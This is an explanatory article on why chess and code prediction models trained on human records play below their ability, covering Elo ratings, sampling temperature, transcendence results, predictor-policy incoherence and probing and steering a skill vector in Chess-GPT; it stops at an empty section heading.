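# Predictive models that play below their ability: chess and code models imitating weaker agents

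## How predictors are trained and how skill is measured

Many neural networks learn from records of human behavior to predict what people will do next. Chess networks of this kind train on millions of games from online sites, and large language models train on text, much of it program code. Chess players overlook threats and programmers write bugs, so the records contain many errors, and a network that predicts people well has to predict those errors too. As a result, it can play weaker chess or write worse code than it would in a different setting.

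*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a network, also called Maia-2, that takes a chess position and the two players' ratings and predicts the move a person would make. The network was given a puzzle in which one move delivers immediate checkmate. With the rating set to 1100, which represents a fairly weak player, its top-ranked move misses the checkmate. At 1500 and above, it ranks the mating move first. The probability it assigns to that move rises from 0.22 at the 1100 setting to 0.45 at 1900. Only the rating changes between settings, while the position and the network's weights, the 23 million numbers set during training, stay the same.

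### Training on what people did

A predictor is a network that has learned to assign probabilities to the next move or token in data that people produced. A token is a unit of text, such as a word, part of a word or a single character. *Chessformer* (2026), the paper behind the newer network Maia-3, defines the chess task as predicting the move a player actually made, given a position from a real game and both players' ratings. The quality of the move is irrelevant to the task. According to the project's website, Maia Chess, visitors should expect many of the mistakes that humans make.

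The training signal is cross-entropy loss. For each recorded position, the network outputs a probability for every possible move. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the recorded move. If q is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if q is 0.05, the loss is 3.0. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process with more positions. Tang and colleagues did this with about 9 billion positions from 169 million games.

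Suppose that in some position 60 of every 100 novices grab a pawn and lose their queen for it, 30 make a harmless retreat, and 10 find the winning move. A network that gives these moves 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90. A network that puts 0.9 on the winning move and 0.05 on each of the others has an average loss of 2.71. The second network has the better chess and by far the worse score. In general, if people play move m with frequency p(m) and the network gives it probability q(m), the average loss is

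−Σ p(m) ln q(m),

and it is smallest when q(m) equals p(m) for every move. The strength of a move appears nowhere in the formula.

Stronger players have different frequencies p(m), so anything that indicates a player's strength helps the prediction. Skill conditioning means making predictions depend on the skill of the person imitated. Maia-2 takes skill as an explicit input. It sorts ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and over, and learns a separate vector of numbers for each band. Other predictors get no such label. For example, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on game records written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The input does not include the ratings, so any clue to the players' strength has to come from the moves so far. A code model is in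 much the same position when it continues a half-finished file by an unknown programmer.

Researchers usually grade chess predictors by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's first choice is the move the human made. Accuracy cannot reach 100 per cent because, as Tang and colleagues point out, even the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position. It measures imitation, and a network could score very well while playing terrible chess, so strength has to be measured separately.

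### Ratings and engines

The usual measure of a chess player is the Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It is a number whose only job is to forecast results. If player a has rating R_a and player b has rating R_b, the expected score of a is

E_a = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. For a player 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The official table of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023) also gives 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points. A score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

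The formula depends only on the difference between two ratings. FIDE's regulations call the scale arbitrary, and University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes, traces the 200-point unit to the US Chess Federation's earlier practice of sorting its members into classes 200 points wide. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who earned it. On Lichess, the free site whose games the Maia networks learned from, an 1800 rating in "rapid" games marks a considerably weaker player than an 1800 in the faster "blitz" games, according to Tang and colleagues. Maia-2 trained on rapid games, so the 1500 rating at which it finds the checkmate is a Lichess rapid rating.

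A rating takes many games to establish, so researchers grade single moves with an engine, a program that searches ahead for the best move and plays far above human level. The standard engine is Stockfish. It scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth about one pawn. The loss from a move is how much lower the score is than it would be after the best available move. A player's centipawn loss is the average of these losses over many moves.

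Centipawns have a defect that Lichess explains in its notes on game analysis: the same loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all. The site therefore converts the engine's score into a chance of winning, with a curve fitted to real games. The formula simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

Giving away 300 centipawns cuts a player's win probability from 50 per cent to about 25 in a level position, but only from 99.6 to 98.8 when the player is 1,500 centipawns ahead. Most studies define a blunder by the win probability it loses, though their thresholds differ. Tang and colleagues count any move that costs 10 points or more. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Maia-2, counts only moves that cost more than 10. In a level position, a 10-point loss is about 110 centipawns, a little over a pawn.

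An engine's grade measures how much a move worsens the player's position, but not how hard the better move was to find. A player's average grade also depends on the positions they reach. Lichess notes that weaker players often refuse to resign, and that the long, lopsided endings that result can raise their accuracy scores, since few moves in a decided game change the outcome. The cleanest comparison gives the same network the same positions at different settings, as Jiao and colleagues did in their experiments.

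### From probabilities to a move

A predictor outputs a probability distribution over moves, and the sampling temperature, T, controls how a move is picked from it. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to one, and draws a move at random using the new probabilities. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the novices' 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely move approaches one.

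This choice can change how strong a network looks. In the position with the loose pawn, a low temperature makes the play worse, because the most common move is the mistake. A low temperature makes the play better in a position where 70 of 100 novices play a sound move and the other 30 are split evenly among six different blunders. A perfect predictor of these novices would blunder three times in ten at T = 1, but never with T near zero. *Otter* (2026), a paper on another human-like chess network, argues that a model which predicts the most common human move will always under-represent rare ones. It also attributes part of the problem to the training loss, in which infrequent blunders carry little weight. But even a network with the right probabilities would never play a blunder that 5 per cent of players make if it always played its most likely move.

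In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2 at the 1100 setting gives the mating move a probability of 0.22, so at a temperature of 1 it would play it about one time in five. At the 1900 setting, the mating move is the model's first choice, but at the same temperature it would still miss it more than half the time.

### Reading and changing the inside of a network

Besides studying a network's moves and ratings, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Language models and the later stages of Maia-2 are transformers, which process input in a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a shared vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds it back to that vector. In Karvonen's model the vector has 512 entries. The output layer, which chess papers call the policy head, turns the final vector into a score for each possible move or token,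 and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

Researchers train a linear probe to test whether the residual stream carries a particular fact, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. They collect several thousand positions where the answer is yes and as many where it is no, run them all through the network, and record the activations. Then they fit a simple classifier, a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, to separate the two groups, and test it on new positions. They keep the classifier simple because a more powerful one might compute the answer itself, even if the activations didn't already contain it in an accessible form. Some facts are still easy to read from almost any scrambling of the input, so Karvonen also fits the same probes to networks with random weights as a baseline.

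What a probe cannot settle is whether the network uses the fact it carries. Steering gets closer to that question. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs and watches what happens to the output:

x′ = x + αv,

where x is the original activation, v the added vector and α its strength. For a "skill" vector, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. A positive α pushes the network towards the strong games and a negative α towards the weak ones. The weights that process each position do not change. If the moves improve, the vector has had a causal effect, though not necessarily a clean one, since any push on the activations may disturb other things as well. A sensible check is to repeat the experiment with a random push, and Jiao and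 colleagues include a control of that kind.

### Base models and post-trained models

A language model that has only learned to predict text is a base model. Most people who use a language model use a post-trained one, which developers have trained further to act as an assistant. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but replaces the broad range of human text with examples of the answers the developers want. Reinforcement learning commonly follows, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* applies both steps to a language model for chess, fine-tuning one version on best moves and another on longer sequences of moves, with reinforcement learning afterwards.

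A base model lowers its loss by matching people, including their errors. Under reinforcement learning, copying a human error is rewarded only if the reward happens to favour it. Whatever holds for base models and for Maia-2, which has had no reinforcement learning stage, therefore needs separate evidence before it is applied to an assistant.

### Displayed and latent skill

Displayed skill is how well a model performs under one prompt, rating setting and sampling method. It can always be measured, and it changes when any of the three changes. Latent skill is the performance that the trained weights can support under some other condition, or after a small intervention. At the 1100 setting, Maia-2 fails to find the checkmate. Changing one input makes the model rank the mating move first, so by this definition the ability was latent.

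That case is easy to classify because the intervention is so slight, but others are harder. A researcher might add a steering vector, replace the output layer with a newly trained one, or retrain the whole network on grandmaster games. After full retraining, the network has plainly learned something new, and it would be odd to credit the original with the result. Elicitation means any procedure meant to bring out performance a model can already support, rather than teach it something new, but the boundary between the two is debatable. It is also unclear whether latent skill is a single quantity. Two procedures may recover different amounts of skill from the same network, or recover its tactics but not its endgames, and the best result so far is only a lower bound on what a better procedure might find.

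Jiao and colleagues contrast two possible explanations for weak play at a low setting. The network may compute less about the position when it imitates a novice, or it may compute the same things but use them differently to choose a move. This raises the questions of what information a network has that its moves don't reveal, and whether a predictor has a skill level of its own or only the levels of the people it can imitate. The answers affect how much we can learn about a model's capabilities from its default outputs, the ones it gives when nobody has tried to elicit better ones.

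## Theory: why accurate prediction requires weaker play, and when a predictor beats its teachers

Karvonen's small chess model, Chess-GPT, learns to infer the players' strength from their moves without being given their ratings (*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*). The ideal inference follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. An example with invented numbers shows why this inference leads to weaker moves.

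### Inferring strength from mistakes

Suppose the training games come from strong and weak players in equal numbers. In one position, a strong player finds the best move with probability 0.8 and plays a tempting blunder with probability 0.1. A weak player finds the best move with probability 0.3 and plays the same blunder with probability 0.5. If the network has no evidence about which type is playing, it minimizes expected loss by averaging their probabilities, giving 0.55 to the best move and 0.30 to the blunder.

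Now suppose the player has already blundered once. On any earlier move, a strong player blunders with probability 0.05 and a weak player with probability 0.25. By Bayes' rule,

P(weak | one blunder) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 5/6.

The network should still average the two types, but with weights of 5/6 and 1/6. The best move now gets (5/6 × 0.3) + (1/6 × 0.8) = 0.38 and the blunder gets (5/6 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 0.1) = 0.43, so the blunder is now the most likely move. A second earlier blunder would widen the gap.

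| The player's record so far | Probability that the player is weak | Best move | Tempting blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| One blunder | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Two blunders | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| One blunder, then two sound moves | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Each blunder multiplies the odds that the player is weak by 0.25/0.05, or 5, and each sound move multiplies them by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. In this position, the blunder becomes the network's first choice once those odds pass 3.5 to 1. From even odds, one earlier blunder is enough to cause that change and two sound moves after it are enough to reverse it, although it would take about seven to return the odds to even.

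Training rewards the network for making this adjustment. For players who have already blundered twice, a network that kept its predictions at 0.55 and 0.30 would have an average loss of 1.15 in this position (counting all the other moves as one), compared with 1.04 for a network that updated them.

The even split between strong and weak players is an assumption. In practice, the mix of players in the training data sets the starting odds. With four weak players for every strong one, the blunder would be the most likely move, at 0.42 to 0.40, before the player had made a move. *Chessformer* reports a similar excess of low-rated games in the data for Maia-3, and the researchers thinned these out so that 22 rating bands would count equally. Maia-3 is given the ratings and doesn't have to infer them, so the balance mainly affects how much training each skill level gets.

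When a network plays a game itself, its own moves become part of the record it predicts from. At a temperature of 1, an ideal predictor still produces realistic games, the ones you would get by picking a strong or a weak player at random and letting that player play to the end. A blunder drawn by chance makes later blunders more likely, as in human games. At a temperature near zero, the starting record matters much more. If there is no evidence of the player's strength, the network plays the best move in this position. Each sound move then lowers the odds that the player is weak, so later predictions shift towards those for a strong player. If the record starts with two blunders, the network blunders in this position every time, whereas a weak player would do so only half the time.

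### Does predicting a weak player require seeing the best move?

A common, stronger claim is that a network has to identify the best move to predict that a weak player will miss it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a well-known argument in this direction in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023). He argues that language models are trained to predict human errors, which is a different task from making them. An actress who knew someone well enough to guess their mistakes could play that person, mistakes included, without being equally error-prone herself. Predicting text can also be far harder than producing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by its factors, but a reader has to factorise the product to predict those factors.

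One commenter on the essay agrees that learning from human text doesn't cap a model at human ability, but rejects the essay's argument for that conclusion. The commenter argues that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same process that led to it, and that nobody can predict a random error in detail. The commenter adds that a loss function may favour an ability that no network of realistic size will learn, just as wanting to win the lottery doesn't enable people to predict the numbers. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the essay only to refute the idea that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than its sources.

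The commenter's distinction is the useful one for chess. A perfect predictor of weak players gives the tempting blunder a probability of 0.5, without having to identify which half of them will play it. The systematic part may also be easy to predict. If novices tend to take any pawn that looks free, a network can learn that habit and predict the capture without calculating that it loses the queen. A network trained only on weak players' moves could therefore become quite accurate without finding the refutation.

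Such a network would still benefit somewhat from identifying the best move, because weak players do sometimes play it. Suppose that, in the example, three other reasonable moves split the remaining probability equally. One network can pick out the best move, while another recognises the blunder but treats the other four moves alike. The first network's average loss is lower than the second's by 0.14 if the players are weak and by 0.82, about six times as much, if they are strong.

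Training therefore rewards calculation much more when a network has to predict both kinds of player. If the network must also infer which kind is playing, calculation always remains somewhat useful, because the strong type keeps about 4 per cent of the weight even after two blunders. When the rating is an input, the network could in principle switch off the calculation at low ratings. In Jiao and colleagues' alternative, the network does the same calculation but uses it differently. Both could produce the same predictions and the same loss, so only examining the inside of a trained network can show which happens.

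### When copying people gives better play than theirs

So far the predictor has been at best as good as the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when it can be better. They call every source of training data an expert, however weak, and say that a model transcends its experts if its average reward on a test is higher than that of the best of them:

R(f̂) > max R(f_i),

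where f_i is the behaviour of expert i, f̂ is the trained model, and the reward R might be the chance of winning after the chosen move. In their basic setting, all the experts face the same positions, and each training example comes from an expert picked at random with equal probability. The model has unlimited data and can represent any function.

Under these conditions the model cannot transcend its experts at a temperature of 1. The distribution that minimises cross-entropy is the plain average of the k experts' distributions, and expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so

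R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i).

An average can't exceed the largest number in it. In the example, the mixed predictor finds the best move 55 per cent of the time, which is the average of the weak player's 30 per cent and the strong player's 80 per cent.

Lowering the temperature changes the result. Near zero, the model picks the likeliest move, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats its best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always playing the move that wins this vote does. Before any blunder, the mixed predictor in the example would choose the best move every time and outplay the strong player in that position. After one blunder, the same network at the same temperature would always blunder again and do worse than the weak player.

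The vote can pick the right move even when every voter is usually wrong, because a move needs only the largest share, not a majority. Suppose two players each find the good move with probability 0.45, but one otherwise leaves a knight hanging and the other leaves a rook hanging. Their average gives 0.45 to the good move and 0.275 to each mistake, so the good move wins. The vote can also pick a blunder when most of the probability is on sound moves. If six sound moves get 10 per cent each and one blunder gets 40 per cent, the blunder wins.

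A model can also outplay a single teacher. *Transcendence* considers a noisy expert who picks a legal move at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best one. With ρ = 0.6 and 30 legal moves, the best move has probability 0.4 + 0.6/30 = 0.42, and each of the others has probability 0.02. The expert errs more than half the time, but a model of this expert never errs at a low temperature. This result depends on the errors being scattered across many moves, unlike the novices' shared blunder in the position with the loose pawn.

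In another proof, each expert plays perfectly in one part of the game and at random elsewhere. Suppose there are three experts, one each for openings, middlegames and endings, and again 30 legal moves. Averaging their move probabilities gives the best move a probability of about 0.36 in every phase and each alternative about 0.02. At low temperature, the model then plays the whole game perfectly, which none of the three experts can do.

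### The ChessFormer experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained several networks called ChessFormer, unrelated to the *Chessformer* paper behind Maia-3. Each has about 50 million parameters and was trained on Lichess games written as text, drawn from roughly a billion games played between January and October 2023. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. None was given the ratings or the board, so each had to infer where the pieces stood from the list of moves.

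The team rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose ratings they had first estimated from games against older Maia bots. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, while the one capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. At a temperature of 1, none of the networks beat its cap, as the theory predicts. The weakest Stockfish level had a rating of about 1550, above all the networks, so the lower ratings were estimated from games that the networks mostly lost. Elsewhere, the paper gives the network capped at 1000 a rating of about 1450 instead of 1500, but either figure is far above its cap.

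The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. The researchers took 100 games played by the 1000-capped network at a temperature of 0.001. For each move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to compare the chances of winning. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the removal of occasional serious mistakes, since a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one move.

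Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to improve on its cap because players rated up to 1500 differ less from each other in their errors than players rated up to 1000. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. As evidence, they measured how varied players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Their measure, entropy, is highest when all legal moves are equally common. It was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500.

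This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. Positions that common are mostly openings and endings, while many decisive blunders happen in the middlegame. Entropy also doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones. It is higher when players divide evenly between two excellent moves than when they all make the same mistake, but voting helps in neither case. A simpler explanation is that all three networks ended up near 1500 because that may be roughly the limit for a network of this size and training. Karvonen's Chess-GPT, whose code the team built on, also plays at about 1500, although the two projects measured strength separately. Training a larger network on the same three sets of games could help decide between the explanations.

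Zhang and colleagues write that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability, and that low temperature only removes errors. The 1000-capped network plays better than the players it learned from because it more often chooses moves that people at that level already know how to find. Still, lowering the temperature raised its rating by hundreds of points without changing its weights, so it may be far stronger than it appears at its default setting.

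### When the teachers share their mistakes

Voting works badly when people make the same mistakes, as weak chess players often do. A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), takes up this problem and distinguishes three ways a model can beat its sources: denoising, which is the voting effect; selection, in which the model relies on whichever source knows most about the question; and generalisation, in which it combines facts that no single source had all of.

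The experiments use language models and many invented facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knows some of the facts and has false beliefs about the rest. When the experts' false beliefs were independent of one another, a model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

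In the selection experiments, experts write more about what they know, as lawyers comment more on questions of law. The model's average then no longer weights everyone equally, which removes an assumption behind the proof that a model can't transcend at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues had noted this possibility and left it for later work. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that beating both requires

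E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r is an expert's average reward on input x, g is the probability that the input came from that expert, and E is the average over test inputs. In plain terms, whoever is better at a type of question must also tend to write more of the text about it. With enough experts, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1 per cent of the facts.

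The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If strong players choose better moves in every position and also supply more of the games, the inequality holds. But at a temperature of 1, a mixture of strong and weak players still can't outplay the strong ones, because any weight on the weak players makes the mixture worse. A network that infers from a clean record that it is following a strong player can at most approach that player's level. To exceed it, the network needs players who are good at different things or a lower temperature.

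Generalisation was harder. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that required linking two facts known to different experts, such as where a company's founder was born. It answered 34 per cent correctly, against 20 per cent for a baseline that uses simple statistical shortcuts. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised the figure above 60 per cent. These experiments test memory of invented facts, and the paper does not cover whether a model can discover skills that none of its sources had.

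### Sharpening whole sequences

Low temperature has another limitation. It works on one move or token at a time, so it can favour a first token that does not begin the likeliest sequence. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) illustrates this with two-token sequences, and the example here uses slightly different numbers. Suppose a model gives probability 0.44 to the sequence "ab", 0.28 to "ba" and 0.28 to "bb". The likeliest sequence begins with a, but the likeliest first token is b, at 0.56. At a temperature of 0.5, the model picks b first 62 per cent of the time. If we instead square the probabilities of the complete sequences and rescale them, the chance of starting with a becomes 0.44² / (0.44² + 0.28² + 0.28²), or 55 per cent. Sampling token by token favours b because its probability combines two sequences, even though each is less likely than "ab".

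Karan and Du built a method that approximates this sharpening of whole sequences. It repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and tends to keep versions that the model assigns a higher probability. It needs no training or answer checker. On math, coding and science tests, it brought base models close to versions trained with reinforcement learning, and it outperformed those versions on some tasks outside the domain of that training. Karan and Du conclude that ordinary sampling understates what base models can do.

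*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) questions this explanation. It reports that such methods don't reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation. A much simpler procedure, which generates several answers in parallel and periodically keeps the likeliest partial ones, reproduced most of the gains. Models fine-tuned to match the sharpened distribution much more closely improved on ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the base model was already reasonably suited to the task. The gains therefore seem to come mostly from finding answers to which the model already gives high probability. A chess network that gives most of its probability to a shared blunder would gain nothing from such a search.

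### A predictor that plans for someone else's mistakes

Sampling one step at a time causes a further problem when the aim is to win. A natural way to get good play from a predictor is to condition it on success, so that it predicts the moves players made in games they went on to win. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show that this can produce poor choices even when every prediction is accurate, a fault they call predictor-policy incoherence.

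One example is a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, whatever comes next, and a player who starts with a diamond but later chooses a heart loses. If players choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they have to pick two more diamonds by luck, while those who start with a heart win half the time. One third of the winners therefore started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. A perfect predictor trained on these players and conditioned on winning opens with a heart two times out of three.

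This is a mistake, because the predictor would not continue like the random players. Once it has played a diamond, conditioning on a win makes it choose diamonds for the other two cards as well, so it would always win. Its opening move reflects how well the random players handled the rest of the game, even though its own later play is better than theirs. Overall it wins two games in three, compared with three in eight for the random players and every game for the best strategy.

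The same thing could happen in chess with a sacrifice that only works if the player finds three difficult moves afterwards. If the players in the data find each one 60 per cent of the time, the sacrifice succeeds about 22 per cent of the time. A network would then predict a higher win rate for a quiet move that wins half the time, even if it would find all three difficult moves when conditioned on winning. Douglas and colleagues describe such an agent as unnecessarily avoiding plans that require several good moves in a row. Neither a larger network nor more data of the same kind would help, because the predictions are already correct.

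They contrast this with an older problem, auto-suggestive delusion, which concerns hidden facts about the past. For example, a model might be trained on the trades of an expert with private information, who only buys when the price is about to rise, so that buying is always followed by a profit. When the model itself buys at random, it still predicts a profit, as if the purchase showed that the buyer had private information. Incoherence concerns the future, because the model chooses its current move as though a less competent player would make the later ones.

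For both problems, Douglas and colleagues propose further training on the model's own actions. In the card game, each round of retraining on the winning games raises the share of diamond openings, from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. They prove that the process converges on an optimal strategy as long as the original players sometimes tried every action. They also trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, conditioned it on winning, and let it play against random opponents. When it moved first, it averaged 0.71 points per game, with wins and draws scored as in chess. Two rounds of training on its own games raised the average to 0.83. When the model moved first, their measure of incoherence fell after the first round but rose after the second to slightly above its starting value. The theory guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit, so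 the experiment shows more clearly that play improved than why it did.

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, refined the definition to separate coherence from good play, since a policy can be consistent with its own later moves and still be bad. They also found an exact link between retraining and temperature. If actions have predictable effects, retraining repeatedly gives the same policy as conditioning the original predictor once on a sharpened reward. In the card game, n rounds of retraining are equivalent to replacing the heart's 1/2 chance of winning with (1/2)ⁿ, so a certain win stands out more with each round. This temperature applies to the reward, whereas the one Zhang and colleagues lowered in ChessFormer applies to the move probabilities and takes no account of who wins.

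Neither Maia-2 nor ChessFormer takes a desired result as input, so the fault doesn't apply to them directly. It is more relevant to a language model prompted to succeed at a long task. Douglas and colleagues suggest it may partly explain why such models need careful prompting. Nobody has yet measured how much it reduces a large model's skill. Karwowski and Douglas tested their theory only on small artificial problems with at most 122 states. They propose chess as a next step because researchers could control the training games and calculate exactly what a coherent player would do.

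## Chess-GPT: a model that infers the player's rating from the moves

In theory, a model that predicts chess moves well should estimate a player's strength from the moves alone, and that estimate should affect how well the model plays. Karvonen gave the first controlled demonstration of both effects with Chess-GPT. In one experiment, Chess-GPT played far worse in games that opened with 20 random moves than in normal games, but adding a "skill" vector to its activations reversed about half of the decline.

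### Training on bare game records

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) traced the project to two earlier results. First, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model from OpenAI, could play chess at a rating of about 1800. Second, researchers had found a representation of the board inside a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Their method worked well on computer-generated games but poorly on human ones, perhaps because they had only about 130,000 human games.

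Far more data was available for chess. Karvonen downloaded 16 million human games from Lichess and trained two networks on them, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the other with 16 layers and 50 million. The networks received only the text of the games, without a board or the rules, yet the larger one made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because in a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn.

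The opponent was Stockfish 16 at level 0, the engine's weakest setting. Karvonen puts its rating at about 1300, based on official tests that gave 1320 with much more thinking time. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which reviews how researchers rate chess language models, warns against comparing such ratings across papers or with ratings on sites like Lichess. Win rates against the same opponent are a more reliable measure. In these win rates, a draw counted as half a win, and if a game was still going after 90 turns, a side ahead by more than 100 centipawns got the win.

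### Finding the rating inside the network

Lichess records the players' ratings, so Karvonen could use them to train a linear probe. The first version predicted White's exact rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, when there were enough moves to judge by. Its average error was 150 points, but the same kind of probe had an average error of only 215 on an untrained network with random weights. Most of the games are between players rated 1550 to 1900, so a probe can get fairly close by always guessing a rating near the average.

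Karvonen then used the probe for an easier task, classifying White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. A player should score about 95 per cent against an opponent rated 500 points lower. The probe's accuracy was 90.5 per cent on the larger network and 88.6 per cent on the smaller, compared with 69.3 and 70.2 per cent on untrained networks of the same sizes.

The probe's partial success on untrained networks may come from surface clues to strength, such as how often the players capture or give check. Only the improvement on that baseline reflects what the network learned by predicting moves. Training the network cut the probe's errors from 30.7 to 9.5 per cent, or by more than two thirds, but cut the error in predicting exact ratings by less than a third. However, the two-way classification excludes players rated between 1550 and 2050, who are most of the players, so the result doesn't show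 that Chess-GPT can estimate a typical player's rating accurately.

Probes for the contents of each square were most accurate, at 99.6 per cent, around layer 12 of 16, while the skill probe was most accurate at the final layer. Karvonen conjectures that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with its estimate of the player's skill, and that the estimate affects the choice of move only in the last layers. If so, a network imitating a weak player may have found better moves than the one it plays.

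This remains a conjecture. No probe tested for candidate moves, and a probe shows where information is easy to read, which may not be where the network uses it. Skill probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate with depth, which Karvonen could not explain, so the late peak may have little to do with training. Jiao and colleagues later studied a similar question in Maia-2. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) finds that, in another chess model with a rating input, the layers with the most influence on certain tactical moves lie deeper as the rating rises, which fits poorly with the idea that skill matters only at the end of the network.

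### Adding and subtracting skill

Karvonen tested whether the network uses its estimate of skill by adding a "skill vector" to its activations or subtracting it from them. Each layer has its own skill vector, the difference between the average activations in strong and weak players' games, again between turns 25 and 35. Taking the difference largely cancels out what the two groups have in common. In the best setting for the larger network, Karvonen added a tenth of the vector to each layer from 11 to 15, at every character of the game record. Subtracting the vector worked best over layers 1 to 15. Too large a change makes the network write random characters, so Karvonen kept to settings that left more than 98 per cent of moves legal.

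The table gives win rates in per cent against Stockfish level 0, with 5,000 games for each figure.

| Network and starting position | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, standard board | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, standard board | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

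By the Elo formula, the larger network performs about 144 points above Stockfish from the standard position and 279 points below it after a random opening. Adding the vector after a random opening reduces that deficit to 48 points. The random opening therefore lowers the network's performance by about 420 points, and the vector restores about 230 of them.

On a standard board, adding the vector raises the larger network's win rate by only 2.7 percentage points. That is more than chance would usually produce in 5,000 games, but Karvonen tried several layers and strengths and reported the best results, which tends to exaggerate small gains. The proposed explanation is that the network plays at about 1500, while the average rating in its training data is 1690, so in a normal game it is already predicting the moves of players better than itself. Raising its estimate of their skill doesn't help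 it predict those moves. Subtracting the vector lowers the estimate below the network's own ability, so its play gets much worse.

This is plausible, although the two ratings come from different scales. The smaller network's gain of 5.2 points fits less well, because that network is weaker and should have even less room for improvement. But the difference between the two gains is small enough to be chance.

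### Do random openings look like weak play?

Chess-GPT's win rate may have collapsed after random openings because the model was predicting weak play, though when Karvonen first saw the result, it could also have meant that the model had learned only superficial patterns. People who open with 20 random moves are probably not strong players, so by the Bayesian reasoning described earlier, a good predictor should continue their games with weak moves. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* compares the collapse with the behavior of GPT-3, an early base model that answered nonsense questions with more nonsense. When asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, GPT-3 answered that it takes two. It could respond more sensibly when prompted to, but a confident answer was the more likely continuation of such a text.

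To check this, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4 per cent of them as low-skill. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe was trained on normal games and has only two possible outputs. When the activations are unlike any in its training data, it could give the same output nearly every time for reasons unrelated to skill.

The steering result is better evidence. The vector comes entirely from normal games, so it was not fitted to random openings. It still multiplied the larger network's win rate by 2.6 after random openings, but made little difference in normal games.

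### Other explanations for the random-board result

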